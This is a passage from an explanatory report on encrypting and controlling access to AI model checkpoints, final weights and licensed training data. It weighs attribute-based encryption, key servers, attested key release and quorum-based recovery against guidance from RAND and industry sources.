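CP-ABE suits checkpoints that a training job saves every hour and many people need to read, because nobody has to approve each request to open one. If 20 evaluators each opened five checkpoints a week, a 3-of-5 quorum would have to give 300 individual approvals, and the officers would probably start approving requests without reading them.

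The laboratory should still use a quorum of custodians for recovery, because recovery is rare and gives access to every checkpoint. An existing key server is a reasonable alternative to CP-ABE if all the evaluators work on the same network. It would record each release and could limit how many checkpoints one person opens. CP-ABE is more useful if evaluators work at several sites, if connections are unreliable, or if the laboratory does not want an online server that can open every checkpoint.

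### Final weights

Final weights have few legitimate readers, and most of those are machines. RAND points out that most uses of model weights do not require flexible read access to all the weights. Attested key release fits this case because it can give the weights to an approved inference program without giving them to a person.

A quorum should approve changes to the list of trusted software and hardware, rather than each release. One administrator then cannot add a program that copies the weights to disk, and routine restarts continue automatically. If the quorum had to approve each release, a company with 500 inference servers that each restart once a week would need 500 approvals a week, and a server that crashed at night would stay down until the officers woke up.

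The security firm Distrust divides the work similarly in its threat model for managing keys. An isolated program starts only from a system image that several people have signed. It accepts a new key for an existing user if the new key is signed with the user's old key or by at least two support engineers. Distrust calls for a quorum of key holders to generate signing keys, which is a more sensitive task.

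The laboratory also needs a backup in case the key server fails permanently. It can split the weights' data key into five shares with Shamir's scheme and store them in separate safes. Recovery is slow, but the laboratory should rarely need it. The shares remain secure against quantum computers if the laboratory never sends them over a network. CP-ABE adds little here unless the weights go to sites that cannot reach the key server.

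### A licensed dataset

A dataset's licence may determine which method to use. Suppose a publisher licenses its books to one project for two years and requires the laboratory to record who uses them. CP-ABE can restrict the books to people whose keys have the attribute "project: 7", but it doesn't record use, and old attribute keys still work after the licence ends. A key server can log every key release and refuse all requests after the end date.

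If researchers also need to work while the server is unavailable, the laboratory could let them keep the data key in approved software for a limited period, accepting that someone might extract it. When the licence ends, the laboratory can delete the server's copy of the key, which makes every remaining encrypted file unreadable to anyone who has not saved the key. This is easier than finding every backup, though the licence may still require the laboratory to delete the files.

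A licence may also restrict where copies are stored. Ladd and colleagues found that customers could be uneasy about encrypted data being stored in regions where nobody was allowed to decrypt it. A publisher might object for the same reason. If the licence forbids copies outside a country, neither CP-ABE nor a key server satisfies it, and the laboratory has to control where the file itself goes.

CP-ABE is the better choice if the licence limits only who may read the data and the readers are spread across several organisations. The publisher could also certify one of the required attributes if the scheme supports several authorities.

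### What RAND advises and what laboratories disclose

In its guide to securing the AI lifecycle, RAND advises developers to use hardware-based encryption for stored weights, keep them on secure servers instead of local devices, and isolate that storage from outside access. RAND mentions neither attribute-based encryption nor a quorum in its controls for weights. These controls fit a key server and protected hardware better than CP-ABE, whose main advantage is letting people open files anywhere without contacting a server.

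A laboratory should decide which attackers it needs to withstand before it chooses an encryption method. A 3-of-5 quorum is strong protection against one bribed employee, but a state might be able to compromise three officers at once. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, which it says developers could introduce within six to 12 months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has the more demanding goal of withstanding top-priority operations by the most capable states.

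The companies that supply and develop AI systems have published more about confidential computing. The NVIDIA documents describe attested key release as a way to deploy a proprietary model on a customer's machines. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that this addresses the lack of trust between the model's owner, the hardware's operator and the data's owner. According to an AI-generated summary on the same page, the protection does not cover availability attacks or flaws in the application.

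Anthropic hosts a paper on confidential inference, which means running a model inside attested hardware. The paper treats the model's owner as one of the parties to the computation. Hosting the paper shows interest in the method but does not establish how Anthropic protects its own weights.

No AI laboratory appears to have disclosed using CP-ABE for its weights. Cloudflare's large deployment protects website keys, and SecNeuron is a research system. The lack of disclosures is weak evidence about what laboratories do in private because, as RAND acknowledges, they cannot responsibly share some security information. But a laboratory that chose CP-ABE would have no public example from another AI developer to follow.
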